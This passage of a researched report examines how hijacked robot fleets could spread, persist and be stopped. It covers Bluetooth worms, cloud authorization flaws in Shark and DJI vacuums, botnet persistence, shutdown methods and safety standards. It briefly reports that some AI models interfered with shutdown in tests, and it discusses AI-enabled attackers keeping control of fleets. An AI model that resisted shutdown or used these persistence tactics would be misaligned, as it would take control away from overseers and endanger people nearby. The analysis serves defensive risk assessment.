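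The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Laflamme tested this spread on only two G1 robots in one room. It also reports that Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud in July, before he published, and that the check blocks the attack he demonstrated. An attacker now needs an account registered to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier.

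The infection would have passed from robot to robot by radio, but infecting each new robot required a response from Unitree's servers, so Unitree could stop the spread by changing those servers. UniPwn didn't depend on them because its shared keys were already public, and an infected robot had everything it needed to attack the next one.

The errors in the G1's own software took longer to fix. A day after Laflamme published, The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixed them. Modern Robotics & A.I. later reported that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. This version reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked this. The official record, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), covers only the G1 EDU, up to version 1.5.2. Nobody has confirmed whether other Unitree robots have the same flaws.

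### Has a robot worm ever spread?

Laflamme's test shows that one robot can infect another, and DARKNAVY's researchers have also done this. An epidemic would need thousands of such infections outside the laboratory. Each new robot would have to be switched on, unpatched and in range, with Bluetooth active. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* says that how far UniPwn spreads in practice depends on how owners configure, patch and operate their robots.

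No public report describes a worm spreading among robots in ordinary use. The security vendor Rescana wrote that researchers had demonstrated exploitation of the UniBLEed flaws "in the wild", which normally means attacks on real victims. Rescana probably used the phrase loosely, because the more detailed accounts by The Hacker News and Paganini describe only Laflamme's own tests. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) also shows that the Bluetooth flaw was not on the American government's list of known exploited flaws.

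The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that no large, disruptive outbreak has happened, because people would notice robots that reboot or walk off. It is weaker evidence against a small, quiet one, because few owners monitor what their robot's computer is running, and a worm that only copied itself might go unnoticed for months.

### The epidemic threshold

Epidemiologists predict whether an outbreak will grow by estimating how many new cases each case causes. For robots, a simple version of the calculation is:

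New infections per infected robot = contacts per day × share of contacts that are vulnerable × success rate × days infectious

A contact is another robot that comes within radio range for long enough to be attacked. It is vulnerable if it still has the flaw. The success rate is the share of attacks on vulnerable robots that work. A robot stays infectious until someone cleans it, switches it off or cuts its radio link. If the result is above 1, the epidemic threshold, each infected robot infects more than one other on average and the outbreak grows; below 1, it dies out.

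Two invented cases show how much depends on where the robots are:

| | Scattered robots | Warehouse fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts per day | 2 | 20 |
| Share of contacts that are vulnerable | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Success rate | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Days infectious | 10 | 10 |
| New infections per infected robot | 0.8 | 144 |

The scattered robots meet few others, and most of those are different models or already patched. The first infected robot causes 0.8 new infections on average, these cause 0.64 more, and so on, until the outbreak ends at about five robots including the first. An attacker who wanted 5,000 robots would have to infect about 1,000 directly. But 0.8 is only slightly below the threshold, which is an average of 1 new infection per infected robot. If one model became more popular and the vulnerable share rose from 5% to 6.25%, the average would be exactly 1.

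In the warehouse, the result of 144 is far above the threshold. That number describes how strongly the outbreak grows at the start. A robot may actually infect far fewer others, because the building may not hold that many and infected robots soon meet mostly robots that are already infected. Suppose the warehouse has 200 robots that meet at random, 180 of them vulnerable. Counting in whole days, one infected robot would become about 15 by the end of the first day and about 130 by the end of the second. On the third day, the infection would reach every vulnerable robot.

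To keep this outbreak below the threshold, the operator would have to clean each infected robot within about 100 minutes, or patch enough robots that fewer than one in 160 was vulnerable. Few operators could clean robots that quickly by hand. Patching is feasible if a fix exists and the operator can install it on the whole fleet before the outbreak starts.

Even an outbreak that infects a whole warehouse stays there unless something carries it out, such as a robot sent away for repair. Suppose that each of the 180 infected robots has a 0.5% chance of starting an outbreak at another warehouse before someone cleans it. Each infected warehouse would then infect 0.9 others on average, and the epidemic would die out after a few sites. If the chance were 1%, each warehouse would infect 1.8 others on average, and the epidemic would grow from site to site.

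### What earlier worms needed to spread

Computer worms have passed the epidemic threshold many times. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) analyzes Slammer, a worm that attacked computers running Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003. In its first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within 10 minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet, and it infected at least 75,000 in all. It carried no destructive program, but its traffic overloaded networks, and airlines canceled flights. Microsoft had released a patch the previous July. Many network operators began blocking the worm within an hour, but by then almost every vulnerable machine was infected.

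The formula for robots also explains why Slammer spread so fast even though vulnerable machines were rare. An infected computer tried about 4,000 random internet addresses per second on average. About 75,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses, or one in 57,000, belonged to a vulnerable machine, so each infected computer found a new victim about every 14 seconds. Because each victim immediately started doing the same, the total would double about every 10 seconds, close to the 8.5 seconds that Moore and colleagues measured.

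Mirai is a closer comparison because it infected cameras, routers and other small devices that nobody watches. It logged in with factory-set passwords, a weakness similar to the one in Yarbo's mowers. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* traces it to a single machine on 1 August 2016. It doubled every 76 minutes in its early hours and had infected over 65,000 devices by the end of its first day. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) puts its peak at 600,000. The attackers used the infected devices to flood websites with traffic.

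Slammer and Mirai could attack a machine on another continent as easily as one in the next room, but a worm that spreads by Bluetooth can reach only nearby machines. Most robots in homes are behind a router that blocks unsolicited connections from the internet, so a worm like Mirai could reach few of them directly. If many robots did accept such connections, the small size of a fleet would not protect it. Moore and colleagues calculate that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour.

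The best comparison for a worm that travels by short-range radio is an infection that Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues built in *IoT Goes Nuclear*, which could pass between Philips Hue smart lamps. It was possible because a check meant to limit takeovers to a few centimeters didn't work properly, and because Philips protected the lamps' updates with a shared key, which the researchers extracted using equipment worth a few hundred dollars. They made lamps flicker from a moving car over 70 meters away, and took over others in an office building from a drone.

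The researchers estimated how many lamps the worm would need to spread through a city, without releasing it in one. They used percolation theory, which describes when scattered points join into one large network. In an area the size of Paris, about 105 square kilometers, the worm would spread everywhere if there were more than about 15,000 randomly placed lamps and die out if there were fewer. They thought Paris almost certainly had more than that. Philips has since fixed the takeover flaw.

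A blog summary of the paper, *IoT goes nuclear* (2017), gives the assumed radio range as 100 meters. With that range, each lamp would have about 4.5 others within reach at the critical density. This is well above 1 because lamps don't move and a lamp's neighbors are mostly near one another, so many attempts to spread the infection reach lamps that already have it. The same would be true of robots that stay in one place, so the simple formula overestimates how easily an infection would spread among them.

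The critical number also depends heavily on range. If walls and furniture cut the range from 100 meters to 10, the area each device can reach shrinks to a hundredth, and the worm would need about 1.5 million devices to spread across Paris instead of 15,000. Humanoids number only in the tens of thousands worldwide, so no city is close to that density. Robots that walk around a city would need a lower density than lamps, because they keep coming within range of new devices. For now, a Bluetooth worm among humanoids is mainly a danger to places that keep many of them together, such as warehouses, laboratories and the maker's own factory. A robot infected in the factory could also carry the worm to its buyer.

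### Commanding a fleet through its cloud

Density and radio range don't matter if the attacker goes through the fleet cloud, because the robots are already connected to it. The attacker needs only a way to send commands that the cloud will pass on. In 2026, researchers found this kind of access to two fleets of robot vacuums.

The larger fleet belonged to Shark, a brand of the American company SharkNinja. Each vacuum contains a digital certificate that proves its identity to servers SharkNinja rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS). A researcher who publishes as tokay0 extracted the certificate from a vacuum he had bought. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, he found that SharkNinja had never restricted the certificate to that vacuum, so it could also send commands to others. He used it to run commands with root access on a second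 vacuum, of a different model, and to watch through its camera.

A penetration tester at the security company Finite State calls this a failure to separate authentication from authorization (quoted in Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*). The servers correctly checked who was sending a command but not whether that sender had the right to command that particular robot.

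To find out how many vacuums the flaw might affect, tokay0 watched the traffic for 24 hours in one AWS region, a group of data centers that Amazon keeps separate from its others. He counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices, or 44%, replied to a command probe. Tom's Hardware stresses that he didn't take control of them. He tested control only on vacuums he owned. The replies make it likely that an attacker could have commanded many robots, but they don't show how many would have carried out a harmful command.

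CyberInsider (2026) reports that tokay0 recorded more than 10.5 million messages from the fleet's ordinary traffic in those 24 hours, or about 120 per second. At that rate, an attacker could have sent one command to each of the 673,816 vacuums in about an hour and a half, unless Amazon or SharkNinja noticed and intervened. A worm spreading by Bluetooth could hardly reach that many homes.

SharkNinja fixed the flaw 141 days after the researcher first reported it. He sent his report on 1 March 2026, and the company acknowledged it on 12 March. On 27 April it told him the report was under review, and on 3 July it promised to finish by 10 July. When that date passed without a fix, he published his findings on 13 July but withheld the attack code. SharkNinja released the fix a week later, on 20 July.

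The other fleet was DJI's Romo vacuums. The engineer Sammy Azdoufal reached roughly 6,700 of them by accident, or nearly 7,000 in 24 countries according to Fortune (2026). He used an AI coding tool to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers, then connected using his own vacuum's credentials. DroneXL (2026) explains that the system passing messages between the vacuums and DJI's cloud didn't limit users to their own devices. Azdoufal could see through the cameras, listen through the microphones and view floor plans of strangers' homes. DJI patched the flaw within weeks and later paid him $30,000.

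This was the same kind of mistake as Shark's, made by a different company with its own system. It was easier to exploit because Azdoufal didn't have to extract anything from protected hardware. Yarbo's mowers and the mower that IOActive's AI agent examined allowed similar access, so the mistake is evidently common among makers of household robots.

In both vacuum cases, the researcher used only the access given to one robot or one customer. An attacker who broke into the maker's servers could do more, and might also be able to send false updates to the fleet. Careful makers defend against this by signing each update with a secret key that they store elsewhere, so that robots reject software without the right signature. The robots must be able to check the signature without containing the key that makes it. Philips lamps, however, contained the key that protected their updates, so anyone who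 extracted it could produce an update that other lamps would accept. Neither tokay0 nor Azdoufal showed that he could send a false update, but an attacker who can already run commands on a vacuum with root access has little need for one.

### How the cloud helps the defender

An attacker can reach many robots through the fleet cloud, but the maker can also use it to fix a flaw for every owner at once. SharkNinja could fix its flaw by changing the permissions in its own AWS account. Owners didn't have to install anything, and even a vacuum with years-old software was protected. Vacuum Wars' *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Exposes Data* says that DJI's fixes also required no action from owners, since connected vacuums received them automatically.

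A flaw in the robots themselves takes longer to fix than one in the maker's cloud, because each robot has to install new firmware. The UniBLEed attack used both kinds of flaw. Unitree closed the gap in its cloud for all G1 robots together, about two months after Laflamme's report. The firmware that reportedly fixes the Bluetooth errors came out later and protects only the robots that install it. If a worm needs no cloud, like the one UniPwn describes, and infected robots also block updates, the maker has no way to stop the outbreak centrally.

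This advantage helps little if the maker doesn't use it. SharkNinja needed only to change some permissions, yet the flaw went unfixed for 141 days, far longer than the hour and a half an attacker might have needed. The researcher had also told the company exactly what was wrong. If an attacker had kept the flaw secret, SharkNinja would first have had to notice the attack and work out how the commands were getting through.

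Closing the hole also doesn't undo what the attacker has already done. Someone with root access to a vacuum could have installed a program that takes orders from a different server, and the vacuum would keep running it after SharkNinja corrected the permissions. A quick fix in the cloud prevents new takeovers, but the attacker's program still has to be removed from every robot already infected.

### Why one flaw doesn't reach all robots

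Both ways of spreading reach only robots that share the same flaw or the same cloud. The certificate from tokay0's vacuum gave him no access to DJI's vacuums, even though SharkNinja and DJI had made the same kind of mistake. SharkNinja had set its own permissions wrongly, so other companies that rent servers from Amazon didn't automatically have the same flaw. A robot infected through UniPwn could attack other Unitree robots, but a warehouse arm or a Shark vacuum next to it would not respond to the same messages.

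An attacker can also face barriers within a single maker's fleet. A Shark certificate works only in its own AWS region. Amazon has 39 regions, according to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), though nothing suggests that Shark vacuums use them all. Another Shark vacuum with older firmware had stricter permissions, according to CyberInsider, which suggests that the mistake didn't affect every generation. These obstacles are modest, and an attacker could get around the regional limit by buying a vacuum in each region where Shark sells them.

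Spreading from one maker's robots to another's is harder. The 1.5 million serial numbers that tokay0 saw equal about 5% of the 32.7 million home cleaning robots shipped in 2025 alone, and a smaller share of all those in use. To command most of the world's vacuums, an attacker would need a separate way into each large maker's fleet, and still more to reach humanoids, drones and robotaxis.

Since the same types of mistake occur at many companies, a skilled attacker could probably collect several flaws, and AI tools make the search easier. Using them together is harder, because all must remain unfixed until the day of the attack. If he has five, and each has an 80% chance of remaining unfixed until then, the chance that all five still work is about 33%. Using one early wouldn't help, because that attack would prompt other makers to check their own systems. He could use whichever flaws remained,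 but he would then control fewer robots.

A flaw can get past these barriers if it is in a shared component. The faulty distance check in the Philips lamps, for instance, was in code from Atmel, which supplied the lamps' radio chips, so other products with the same code could have had the same error. Many robots run Linux or ROS, and a serious flaw in either could affect many makers at once. The attacker would still need a way to reach the faulty component in each robot, and makers differ in which parts they switch on and expose to a network.

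One flaw could reach more robots as the industry grows. Unitree's dogs and humanoids already share a codebase. If many makers licensed the same operating system, AI model or cloud service, as phone makers license Android, a single flaw in it could expose most of the market. The supplier could also fix the flaw for all of those makers, but it would need to act faster than SharkNinja did.

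## Persistence: keeping control after discovery

Once hijacked robots start to hurt people, their makers and owners try to regain control, and the attacker keeps only the robots on which they fail. The best evidence of how well such efforts work comes from botnets, networks of hijacked devices that an attacker controls. Some botnet infections have lasted for years, including years when the attackers could no longer use them.

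### What control has to survive

The simplest remedy is to restart the robot. This clears its working memory and removes any program that exists only there. But if the attacker has saved the program to permanent storage and set it to start with the robot, it will run again after the restart.

A software update replaces some or all of the robot's stored programs and can also close the flaw that let the attacker in. It ends the attacker's control only if the robot installs it and it overwrites the part of the software he changed. According to Makris, a program planted through UniPwn could prevent the robot from installing the update.

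A factory reset deletes the owner's settings and restores the original software. Many devices keep the copy they restore from in their own storage, so an attacker who has altered that copy keeps control after the reset. Even an unaltered copy may be an old version that still has the flaw the attacker used.

Next, the maker can replace the stolen credentials (passwords, keys or certificates) the attacker has been using. This locks out someone logging in from outside but does not stop a program already running on the robot.

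Finally, the owner can take the robot out of service. Scrapping it destroys the attacker's software, and the attacker can make up the loss only by infecting another robot.

| Where control resides | What it can survive | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | New credentials | A restart |
| Stored software, including firmware | Restarts, new credentials, some updates and some resets | Clean software from a source the attacker can't alter |
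| Stolen credentials | Restarts, resets and many updates | New credentials |
| Update channel | Any cleaning of the robot alone | The maker retakes the channel and, if necessary, replaces the signing key |
| Fleet cloud | Any cleaning of the robot alone | The maker removes the attacker from its servers and closes the flaw |

The maker has to recover its own servers first, because an attacker who still controls the cloud or the update channel can retake each robot soon after its owner has cleaned it. If the attacker has also stolen the key that signs updates, the maker must give every robot a new key, and robots that already run the attacker's software can reject it.

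Engineers can build a device so that even a deep infection can be removed. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes such a design for small connected devices. Each device has a recovery program that ordinary software can't overwrite. A central hub can make the device run this program within a set time and fetch clean software. An attacker might still block the connection to the hub or try to ruin the device permanently, though a ruined robot would be of no further use to the attacker.

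### Infections that come back

Mirai, the 2016 botnet of cameras and routers, deleted its own file once it was running, so it existed only in memory and a restart removed it. Even so, Antonakakis and colleagues counted a steady 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices in September 2016, and about 100,000 were still infected in late February 2017, three months after the peak.

The population of infected devices persisted even though restarting a camera removed Mirai. The camera still had the factory-set password that had let Mirai in, and other infected devices were constantly searching for such cameras. The official advice, summarized in *Turning Internet of Things(IoT) into Internet of Vulnerabilities (IoV)* (2017), was therefore to restart the device and change its password.

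Hajime, a botnet that attacked many of the same devices, shows how high the turnover can be. In *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, Herwig, Harvey and colleagues tracked it for four months in 2018. The median infection lasted about five hours, yet until late March roughly 40,000 devices were active at any time. The researchers think devices were restarting and being reinfected, but they couldn't observe restarts directly. They also found that infections were generally shorter in the United States than in India or Brazil, which counts against this explanation because earlier work had found that home routers restart far less often in rich countries.

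Hajime's operator could also replace the devices he lost by exploiting a new flaw. He started using one on 24 March 2018, and the number of active infections rose from about 43,000 to 93,000 in a day and a half. An attacker with several flaws in reserve, or an AI system that keeps finding new ones, could do the same after each fix.

But an attacker who has to keep retaking devices may lose them to someone else. In The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?* (2017), the security researcher Ken Munro says video recorders restarted at random and rival attackers raced to retake them, so nobody could build a single large botnet. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 separate groups of control servers, and Mirai shut down competing infections on the devices it entered. Later botnets reduced this problem by surviving restarts. *The End of the Canonical IoT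 Botnet* (2023) lists Mozi among the many Mirai variants that did so.

Mirai shrank most on networks whose operators seem to have intervened. Between September 2016 and February 2017, infections on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5%, or more than 38,000 devices. Antonakakis and colleagues infer from falls like this that some operators intervened, but they don't know how.

A cleaned robot could be reinfected only if the route the infection used were still open. A humanoid infected over Bluetooth and then cleaned is safe from that worm if no infected robot comes near it. An attacker who commanded a vacuum through a flaw in the maker's cloud can't use that route again once the maker fixes the flaw.

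### Infected machines that no longer obey

VPNFilter, which researchers revealed in 2018, was built to survive a restart, but only part of it did. It had infected more than 500,000 routers and storage devices in 54 countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *DoJ Cripples VPNFilter Botnet, But Doesn't Slay It*. The American government attributed it to Sofacy, a hacking group that Fortune (2018) describes as strongly linked to the Russian government.

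A small loader stayed on the device through a restart. The restart removed the main program, which could steal data or carry out attacks, but the loader then contacted the attackers' servers to fetch it again. The FBI obtained court orders to seize an internet domain that the loader used for this. The U.S. Department of Justice explained in *Justice Department Announces Actions to Disrupt Advanced Persistent Threat 28 Botnet* that when owners restarted their devices, the loader would contact an FBI server instead. The server recorded the device's address so that internet providers could help the owner clean it.

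The loaders remained on the devices after the seizure, and the Justice Department warned that the devices could be reinfected. But the attackers had lost an automatic way to reinstall their main program, and Fortune reported that they would probably need a much more laborious method.

The Conficker worm began attacking Windows computers in November 2008. Infected computers looked for instructions at 250 new internet domains every day, and the attackers needed to register only one of them. An industry coalition registered or blocked all 250 each day, but small mistakes on two days in March 2009 let the attackers update some of the computers. The new version used 50,000 domains a day and could also pass updates directly from one machine to another. The coalition still mostly cut the attackers off, and they later abandoned the botnet.

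Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million computers were still infected with the Conficker worm about six years after it appeared. The number of infected computers grew until about the end of 2010, long after Microsoft issued a patch, and then fell slowly. In the median country it fell by 37% a year, halving about every 77 weeks, and in the slowest countries it fell by about 23% a year.

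Conficker made itself hard to remove by disabling Windows updates and popular antivirus programs. Several countries, including Germany and Japan, had national centers that helped people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that cleanup was faster there. Cleanup seemed even slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP.

By then the infected computers were not receiving commands, so a count of infected machines can greatly overstate how many an attacker controls. But the computers still posed a risk. Asghari and colleagues compared internet addresses and found that about 15% of those infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also had Conficker. The overlap was 6% when they compared addresses day by day. Similarly, if one attacker loses control of a neglected robot, another who finds the same weakness could take it over.

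Conficker probably also lasted so long because it did so little. The researchers suggest that some internet providers didn't think a neutralized botnet was worth the cost of cleanup. A family would act much sooner if its robot had attacked someone.

### How fast a hijacked fleet would shrink

A simple model assumes that the number of infected robots halves every h days:

Robots still infected after t days = starting number × (1/2)^(t/h)

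Suppose an attacker starts with a million robots, and the number they control halves every h days. If h is 3 days, it halves ten times in 30 days and about 1,000 robots remain. If h is 60 days, about 700,000 remain after 30 days.

Asghari and colleagues found that a constant rate of decline fitted Conficker well in almost all of the 62 countries they studied. This supports the assumption of a steady rate, even though one would expect careful owners to clean their machines first and the decline to slow afterwards.

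Reinfection lengthens the halving time. If a fraction p of cleaned robots are reinfected immediately, it rises from h to h / (1 − p). With h at 3 days and 95% of cleaned robots reinfected, it becomes 3 / 0.05, or 60 days. Owners in the slow case may therefore be cleaning robots just as quickly as those in the fast case, and preventing reinfection would help far more than asking them to clean faster.

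A fix in the cloud causes a sudden drop in the number of robots the attacker controls, instead of a gradual decline. Suppose h is 60 days and the attacker commands 90% of the robots only through a flaw in the maker's cloud, with none of his own software installed on them. The maker closes the flaw on day 5.

| Days after discovery | h = 3 days | h = 60 days | h = 60 days, cloud fix on day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
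| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 315,000 | 944,000 | 94,000 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 707,000 | 71,000 |
| 90 | 0 | 354,000 | 35,000 |

A careful attacker would install his own program on every robot before day 5, which would prevent this drop.

These values of h are invented because nobody has published a measured one for a hijacked robot fleet. Evidence on robot updates suggests that h would vary enormously between makers.

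### Which robots get clean software

Vacuum makers took from a few weeks (DJI) to 141 days (SharkNinja) to repair their fleets, and only about half of the robot flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database have a confirmed fix.

An update is a dependable remedy only if the robot can tell a real one from a fake. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* describes base stations for several Ecovacs robot vacuums that didn't check that new firmware came from the maker. The Wi-Fi link between vacuum and station also had a predictable key, so an attacker could send the station a malicious update. CISA published its advisory on 15 May 2025, and by 10 July Ecovacs had pushed fixes for all affected models to users. CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaws, so the case doesn't show an attacker keeping control of the machines.

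Yarbo's yard robots had a hidden function that gave the maker remote access. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413*, an advisory from a group of security researchers, says that the function survived both factory resets and ordinary firmware updates, and that owners couldn't turn it off in the settings. TechSpot reports that if an owner deleted the function's files, the next update restored them. An attacker who used this access would not have needed a persistent program of his own, because resets and updates would have left the access in place. Yarbo could still close it for everyone, and Fox News reports that the company accepted the main findings and began sending out fixes.

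If the maker doesn't act, owners have to. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports that over 87% of infected household and small devices are on broadband networks, so cleanup depends mainly on consumers and their internet providers. *Am I Infected?* (2025) surveyed people who had used a service that checks home devices. Of 13 people with malware whose cleanup the researchers couldn't confirm, seven had tried nothing, although almost all of them understood that they should. The group is very small, but the result fits the slow decline of Conficker.

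The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to do more. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says these duties also cover products that the maker no longer supports.

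The duty to fix flaws starts later, on 11 December 2027, when most of the Act takes effect, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Makers will then have to deal with vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, according to the law firm Matheson. Products sold before that date are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. For a robot vacuum sold in the EU in 2026, the Act therefore requires the maker to report an attack but not to repair the flaw behind it. Even the reporting duty probably wouldn't apply to a flaw like Shark's if only a researcher testing his own vacuums had used it.

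### Hours or months

How much persistence an attacker needs depends on the harm he intends. In a quick attack, the robots might strike people nearby, start fires or wreck equipment within hours, before most owners know what is happening. Even if the number of robots he controls halves every 3 days (h = 3 days), he has about 94% of them after six hours. He does need to stay hidden until he gives the order, but that is easier than keeping control afterwards because nobody is trying to remove him yet.

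A campaign to keep a country from restoring its food or power supply, or to hunt people who had gone into hiding, would take weeks or months, and the robots would have to keep working while defenders cleaned or destroyed them. Suppose the attacker starts with a million robots and needs at least 100,000. If the number he controls halves every 3 days (h = 3), he can continue for about 10 days. If it halves every 60 days, he can continue for about 200.

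Mirai's operators carried out both brief and sustained attacks, though they damaged only networks. An attack on the internet company Dyn on 21 October 2016 kept people from reaching Amazon, Netflix and many other sites. In November, a faulty version of Mirai tried to infect about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers and knocked them offline without gaining lasting control of them. The man behind that version also attacked Lonestar Cell, a Liberian phone company, 616 times over several months. Cloudflare reports that a competitor had paid him $10,000. British police arrested him. The risk of arrest grows with the length of a campaign, but it would matter less to a hostile state or an AI system.

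Persistence takes much more effort in a long campaign than in a quick attack, where it takes almost none. When estimating the whole chain, an analyst should treat the two separately and not combine the easy persistence of a quick attack with the greater harm of a long campaign.

No public demonstration appears to show an attacker keeping control of a robot fleet for weeks while the maker tried to remove them. The researchers who reached thousands of vacuums and mowers reported the flaws and didn't try to stay. Yarbo's hidden access had lasted because the company wanted it there, and the claim about UniPwn is that an attacker could use it to block updates. The botnets survived active opposition, but they ran on cameras, routers and Windows computers, whose owners often didn't know anything was wrong.

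## Shutdown: whether hijacked robots can be stopped

Defenders can try to stop a hijacked robot without first removing the attacker's software. They can use an emergency stop, send a command from the robot's operator or fleet cloud, cut its network connection or power, or use physical force. An attacker with root access can defeat several of these methods by changing a program.

### Six ways to stop a robot

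The times below are rough, and they start when someone acts.

| Method | Does it depend on software the attacker may control? | Robots stopped at once | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Not if it cuts motor power directly | One robot or one factory cell | Seconds |
| Operator command | Yes | Usually one | Seconds |
| Fleet-cloud disablement | Yes, in the cloud and often on the robot | Up to a whole fleet | Minutes, if the robots are online |
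| Loss of network | Only in how the robot reacts | All connected robots in an area | Minutes to hours |
| Loss of charging | No | All robots that use the supply | Often one to two hours of movement |
| Physical force | No | Usually one | Seconds to hours |

A stop button that cuts power to the motors works whatever the robot's computer is doing, but one that only sends the computer a message works only if the program running there acts on it. The two can look identical from outside. Some makers add a safety controller, a separate computer that steps in when the main one misbehaves. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes one in Digit, the company's humanoid. An attacker then has to take over both computers, which is harder but still possible. In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers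 detected a fault and shut the plant down, which exposed the attack.

The robot's own software usually receives an operator's command. In DARKNAVY's demonstration, the humanoid stopped responding to its controller before it rushed at the reporter.

A maker can send a stop command to a whole fleet through the cloud, or switch off its servers so that the robots receive no new orders. Like fixes made in the cloud, both measures work only on robots that aren't already running the attacker's own program.

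Cutting the network has a similar effect on robots that rely on a distant computer to decide what to do, but a robot with a capable AI model on board can keep operating without a connection. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a robot without the hardware to run a large model is probably less useful to an AI-enabled attacker. Makers also program how a robot responds to a lost connection (many drones fly back to where they took off), and someone with root access may be able to change that response.

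Almost anyone nearby can try to stop a hijacked robot by physical force. Most household robots have an owner a few meters away, who can pick up a robot vacuum or shut a door on it. Unitree's G1 humanoid weighs about 35 kg, so a determined adult could often knock one over, at some risk of injury. A group of humanoids or a drone overhead would be much harder to stop.

All of this assumes that someone has decided to act. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the case for a simple off switch depends on people noticing the danger in time, finding the machines responsible and stopping them without creating a greater hazard. Cutting a city's mobile network, for example, would also cut off emergency calls. They add that automatic limits can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause.

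In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the model that controls a robot may also be an obstacle. A stop that bypasses the model avoids this problem.

### How an operator can lose control of a robot dog

On 27 July 2026, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, an advisory on three flaws in a military robot dog made by an American company. The flaws involve version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app.

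One flaw is the control page without a login, which let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch through the cameras, steer the robot and operate its emergency stop. Another let someone with a modified app join the operator's session unnoticed and partly interact with the robot. The third, and the most serious for shutdown, let an attacker on the local network disconnect the real operator, take over communication with the robot and keep the operator from regaining control.

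The attacker therefore needed access to the robot's local network, and an internet connection alone was not enough. INCIBE reported no fix, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found that there was still none in December. INCIBE doesn't describe any way to disable a physical switch, so a person next to the robot might still be able to stop it.

Getting onto the network may not be very hard. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), which covers an earlier version of the system, reported that the app contained the robot's Wi-Fi credentials. It also described how an attacker could impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control of the robot, which can be reached over mobile networks as well as Wi-Fi. INCIBE reported no fix for those flaws either, though it doesn't say whether they affect the newer version. Neither advisory lists any known attacks.

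### What safety standards require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that the standard requires an emergency stop that ends all hazardous machine functions. It also requires a protective stop, which safety devices can trigger automatically, for instance when a person comes too close. Since 7 September 2026, EU authorities have presumed that a maker who follows the standard meets the legal safety requirements it covers.

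The standard also sets how reliable each function should be, using performance levels from a (lowest) to e (highest). The default is c for the emergency stop and d for the protective stop, though a designer can choose another level after a more thorough risk assessment. At level d, the chance of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

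Those figures cover accidental faults but not sabotage. A stop that would fail by chance once in a million hours can fail immediately if an attacker can rewrite its software. The new edition of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) adds cybersecurity requirements, but only those that affect the safety of industrial robots. A factory arm that meets the standard should therefore have a dependable stop for ordinary accidents, but whether the stop would still work in a deliberate attack depends on how the maker built it.

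The standard doesn't cover most robots in the scenarios. The scope of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer products, service robots in public places, airborne robots, and military and police robots. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance.

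ISO is writing a separate standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, for machines on legs or wheels that need active control to stay upright. It reached the committee-draft stage in 2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so the standard is due around mid-2028. It will apply only in workplaces closed to the public, which excludes homes. It also won't cover drones, road vehicles or robots that a person steers entirely by remote control.

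The standard may also leave makers a lot of freedom in how a robot stops. Vicentini, who chairs the working group, told MIT Technology Review that the designer decides how to solve the problem.

### Why cutting power to a legged robot is dangerous

A factory arm is bolted to the floor, and cutting its power normally makes it safe. But a walking humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, written by the chief technology officer of a company that sells robot safety systems, warns that an immediate power cut can cause a fall more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the shutdown.

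The article's example robot weighs 150 pounds, or about 68 kg. If its center of mass drops by 75 cm as it falls, it releases 68 × 9.8 × 0.75, or about 500 joules. This is the same energy as a 20 kg weight dropped from about 2.5 meters.

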